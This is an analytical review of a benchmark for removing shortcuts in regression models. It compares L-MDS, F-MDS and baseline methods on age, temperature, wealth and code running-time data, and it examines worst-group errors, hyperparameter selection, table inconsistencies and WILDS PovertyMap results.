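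Full inverse weighting is worse than ERM on all three image datasets, where many cells have only a few examples. DANN is worse than ERM on all four datasets. It is the only independence method in the comparison and enforces the marginal condition, so its poor results are weak evidence about conditional penalties such as CIRCE.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to random variation between runs. On faces, most methods have a standard deviation of about 0.1 years across seeds, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.06. The gain of 0.17 for F-MDS over ERM is larger than chance would normally produce, but the gain of 0.09 for L-MDS may not be. For the wealth index, Xu and colleagues round the standard deviations to 0.0, so the actual values could be as high as about 0.05, and the L-MDS gain of 0.018 may also be due to chance.

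They also rank eight methods by their average place across all the reported measures. L-MDS comes first with 3.55, followed by F-MDS with 3.68 and Rank-N-Contrast with 4.70. The ranking omits square-root weights, which would place third with an average of 4.63 across the four datasets. It also counts every measure equally, so the worst empty cell on UTKFace, which probably contains a single portrait, counts twice, once for the mean absolute error and once for the geometric mean.

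### Worst groups and empty cells

A method could lower the overall error but fail for one camera or country. The next table gives the error for the worst attribute value, followed by the average error in cells without training examples.

| Method | Worst ethnicity group | Worst camera | Worst country | Worst language | Empty cells, age | Empty cells, temperature | Empty cells, wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
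| ERM | 9.19 | 5.95 | 0.679 | 350.3 | 9.83 | 5.22 | 0.744 |
| Square-root weights | 9.02 | 5.85 | 0.670 | 299.4 | 9.78 | 4.75 | 0.753 |
| Inverse weights | 9.62 | 7.13 | 0.750 | 306.3 | 10.88 | 5.13 | 0.748 |
| LDS | 8.90 | 6.44 | 0.712 | 322.4 | **9.46** | 5.26 | **0.714** |
| GroupDRO | 9.02 | 6.00 | 0.648 | – | 9.90 | 5.04 | 0.757 |
| DANN | 9.69 | 6.75 | 0.869 | 348.8 | 10.67 | 5.56 | 1.003 |
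| Rank-N-Contrast | 9.22 | **5.69** | 0.675 | – | 9.91 | **4.71** | 0.773 |
| L-MDS | 8.94 | 5.81 | 0.666 | 299.0 | 9.79 | 4.78 | 0.720 |
| F-MDS | **8.71** | 5.81 | 0.670 | **287.2** | 9.54 | 4.74 | 0.719 |
| Together | 9.04 | 5.78 | **0.642** | 299.5 | 9.96 | 4.82 | 0.715 |

L-MDS and F-MDS improve on ERM in every column, which neither GroupDRO nor Rank-N-Contrast does. For the worst language, F-MDS improves on ERM by a substantial 63 ms. The worst-country figures are less reliable because the test set averages only about 27 images per country (545 images across 20 countries), so a few unusual villages could determine which method looks best.

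LDS has the lowest error in empty cells on two of the three image datasets. If Xu and colleagues used the original form of LDS, which ignores the attribute, then most of the improvement in those cells does not require information about ethnicity or country.

The new methods improve accuracy in sparse cells but reduce it in common ones. On faces, F-MDS lowers the few-shot error from 7.19 to 6.71 years but raises the many-shot error from 4.34 to 4.65. The pattern is similar on the other image datasets, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off. In empty webcam cells, the worst-case error rises from 29.78 °C under ERM to between 30.47 and 32.99 °C under the new methods, although Xu and colleagues write that their methods substantially reduce it.

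### How the settings affect the result

The smoothing kernel in L-MDS and F-MDS has a width $k$, measured in target intervals, and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The appendix gives $k = 5$ and $\sigma = 2$, with square-root weights, for both methods. It also lists test errors for many other settings, and comparing these errors with the main results shows that the main results come from different settings.

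| Method and dataset | Main result | Setting it matches ($k$, $\sigma$) | Error with the stated setting (5, 2) | Range over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-MDS, age | 7.30 | 9, 1 | 7.28 | 7.27 to 7.41 |
| F-MDS, age | 7.22 | 9, 1 | 7.32 | 7.22 to 7.46 |
| L-MDS, temperature | 3.54 | 9, 3 | 3.57 | 3.54 to 3.59 |
| F-MDS, temperature | 3.56 | 9, 2 | 3.56 | 3.56 to 3.63 |
| L-MDS, wealth | 0.486 | 9, 2 | 0.494 | 0.486 to 0.496 |
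| F-MDS, wealth | 0.488 | 9, 2 | 0.489 | 0.488 to 0.500 |

In five of the six cases, the main result equals the lowest or joint-lowest test error in the list. The exception is L-MDS on faces, where the stated setting would have given a slightly better result. Xu and colleagues give no rule for choosing the settings in their description of the experiments. They had validation sets and may have used them, but we would also expect this pattern if they had chosen the settings by test error.

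Choosing the setting by test error would make the results too optimistic. If twelve settings were equally good and the standard deviation between runs were 0.1 years, the lowest five-run average would still be about 0.07 years below the typical one by chance. On faces, the twelve settings of F-MDS have an average error of 7.38 years, practically the same as ERM's 7.39, and six of them do worse than ERM. The headline improvement on faces therefore depends heavily on the setting.

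The results for webcams and wealth are more robust, because L-MDS and F-MDS both beat ERM at every listed setting. Their advantage over the other methods is less certain. On the wealth index, both have an average error of about 0.492 across the listed settings, the same as GroupDRO. The appendix describes only one configuration each for GroupDRO, DANN and Rank-N-Contrast, so these methods may have been tuned less.

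Some evidence counts against deliberate selection of the lowest test error. On the wealth index, L-MDS reached 0.479 with a differently shaped kernel and 0.481 when trained with squared error, but the main comparison includes neither figure. However, the comparison of kernel shapes has a similar problem with its settings. The stated width is 5 for all kernels, but the result for the bell-shaped kernel matches the result for a width of 9.

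### Running times

The largest relative gain is on CodeNet, where L-MDS lowers the error of ERM by 9%, but L-MDS improves on a constant prediction by less than 3%. The test targets are approximately uniform from 0 to 1,000 ms for each language, so always predicting 500 ms gives a mean absolute error of about 250 ms. ERM does worse, at 268.7 ms. Only L-MDS, square-root weights and the combined method do better than the constant.

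Choosing 500 ms as a constant prediction requires knowing that the test set is uniform. The models could not learn this from their training data, where running times followed a bell curve and extremes were rare. ERM's average error in few-shot cells was 529.8 ms. Always predicting 500 ms would never give an error above 500 ms, so ERM's predictions for these cells must often have been on the wrong side of 500 ms. Weighting rare running times more heavily would move predictions towards those times and lower the error, whether or not the model had relied on the programming language.

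It is also unclear whether the training data contain a shortcut. Every language has 1,500 training programs, and Xu and colleagues describe the target distribution as Gaussian without saying whether its centre or width differs between languages. If the distribution is the same for every language, then language is unrelated to running time in training. The formal condition for the problem would still hold, because each language's distribution changes from Gaussian in training to flat in the test. The condition therefore cannot distinguish a broken shortcut from a change in the overall distribution of the target.

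The spreads reported for CodeNet are labelled as variation between five seeds, but they may instead measure the uncertainty from a limited test set. Across methods, they range from 2.5 to 2.8 ms overall and from 8.7 to 11.0 ms for the worst language. Each language has about a thirteenth of the test programs, so its sampling error should be about $\sqrt{13}$, or 3.6, times the overall sampling error. The reported spreads closely match this ratio.

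### Less data and missing ages

Xu and colleagues repeated the age experiment with smaller random samples of the training portraits.

| Share of the training data | ERM | L-MDS | F-MDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.30 | 7.22 |
| 50% | 8.13 | 7.99 | 8.02 |
| 20% | 10.33 | 10.08 | 10.12 |
| 10% | 14.02 | 13.11 | 12.65 |

The advantage of the new methods is much larger at 10%, with only about 1,760 portraits left. Most of it comes from empty cells, where F-MDS lowers the error from 18.55 to 15.65 years. In medium-shot cells, the error rises from 8.32 to 9.04 years. The results have no standard deviations, and ERM is the only baseline. LDS or square-root weights might have produced much of the same gain.

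In the missing-age experiment described earlier, F-MDS lowered the error from 13.53 to 11.98 years in the gaps and from 25.71 to 20.89 years at the extremes. The overall errors of all three methods in that experiment match those in the last row of the table.

The detailed figures confirm that this is no coincidence and that both tables must describe the same predictions. For ERM, the error at ages with training data in the missing-age experiment (10.10) and the error in empty cells in the 10% experiment (18.55) have a weighted average of 14.02 only if 46.4% of the test portraits fall in empty cells. The same calculation gives 46.4% for L-MDS and F-MDS. The errors in the gaps and at the extremes also average to the empty-cell error of the 10% experiment, with a weight of 59% on the gaps for all three methods.

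The training set may have been small and also lacked the chosen ages, or one of the two descriptions may be wrong. Either way, the benchmark contains only one experiment here, so it does not separate the effect of missing ages from the effect of having few portraits. The two tables also give different geometric means, 8.20 and 13.42 years, for what appear to be the same ERM predictions, so either the means were calculated differently or at least one is wrong.

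### What the benchmark leaves out

None of the four datasets includes a control such as the decorrelated training set described earlier, so the gains in sparse cells may come from compensating for too few examples rather than from removing a shortcut. Such a control could be built for CodeNet, because Xu and colleagues chose languages with at least 10,000 programs each in the target range.

The comparison also omits IRM, anchor regression and ISR-Regression, although cameras and countries could serve as environments. It leaves out C-Mixup too, which had already been tested on shortcuts in regression. Because the benchmark mainly compares ways of weighting examples, it cannot show whether weighting works better than these other approaches.

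No independent group appears to have repeated the benchmark, and no revised version seems to have corrected the inconsistencies. On 12 June 2026, the page for Xu and colleagues' paper on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, had no comments or linked dataset.

### PovertyMap with new countries

Other researchers have published many results on PovertyMap, but they divide the data differently. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and deployment, tests models on countries absent from the training set. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) describes the full dataset as 19,669 labelled images from 23 African countries, with the countries divided in five different ways.

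The version that Xu and colleagues use has about 7,000 images from 20 countries, all of which appear in the training data. The difficult cases are combinations that are rare in training, such as a wealthy neighbourhood in a country whose training images mostly show poor villages. *WILDS* tests the model on countries that are absent from the training data, where building materials, crops and the relation between night-time lights and wealth may all differ. Removing a country shortcut might help with both problems, but it cannot teach the model about an unfamiliar country.

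The measures differ too. *WILDS* calculates the correlation between predicted and actual wealth separately for urban and rural areas and reports the lower one. Adding 0.5 points to the predicted wealth of every village in one country does not change the correlation within that country, but it can raise the mean absolute error by up to 0.5.

| Method | Lower of the urban and rural correlations, new countries |
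|---|---|
| ERM | 0.45 |
| CORAL | 0.44 |
| IRM | 0.43 |
| GroupDRO | 0.39 |
| *ERM, with images from the test countries added to training* | 0.60 |

CORAL penalises differences between countries in the averages and covariances of the network's features. No method beat ERM, but the standard deviations are 0.06 or 0.07, so the ranking of the four methods is uncertain. GroupDRO had the lowest correlation here, but in the comparison by Xu and colleagues it beat ERM and had one of the lowest worst-country errors. The extra weight GroupDRO puts on difficult training countries may help in those countries without helping in new ones.

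The last row is a kind of control that the newer benchmark lacks. *WILDS* replaced part of the training data with images from the test countries and kept the evaluation the same. The correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.60, so the new countries are not simply harder to predict. This model could have learned how each test country usually looks and how wealthy it usually is. That knowledge counts as useful in *WILDS*, but it would partly count as a shortcut in a test balanced over countries and wealth levels.

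*WILDS* also has a clearer procedure for choosing settings, tuning each method on a validation set from countries that appear in neither the training nor the test data.

Later results for ERM are similar. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.78 over all areas and 0.45 within urban or rural areas, whichever is worse. The gap is probably large because cities are richer than villages on average. A model can achieve a high overall correlation by telling cities from villages, even if it is poor at ranking one village against another.

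*Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* (2025) lists higher figures for ERM (0.80 and 0.50) and gives 0.81 and 0.46 for mixup. Its ERM and mixup results on other datasets match those of Yao and colleagues to the last digit, so it probably reprints their numbers and isn't an independent check.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports results for a newly trained ResNet-18 on one of the five divisions. Its overall correlation was 0.868 on validation images from the training countries and 0.830 on ten countries it had not seen. These correlations combine urban and rural areas, so the modest overall drop could hide much larger losses within either group.
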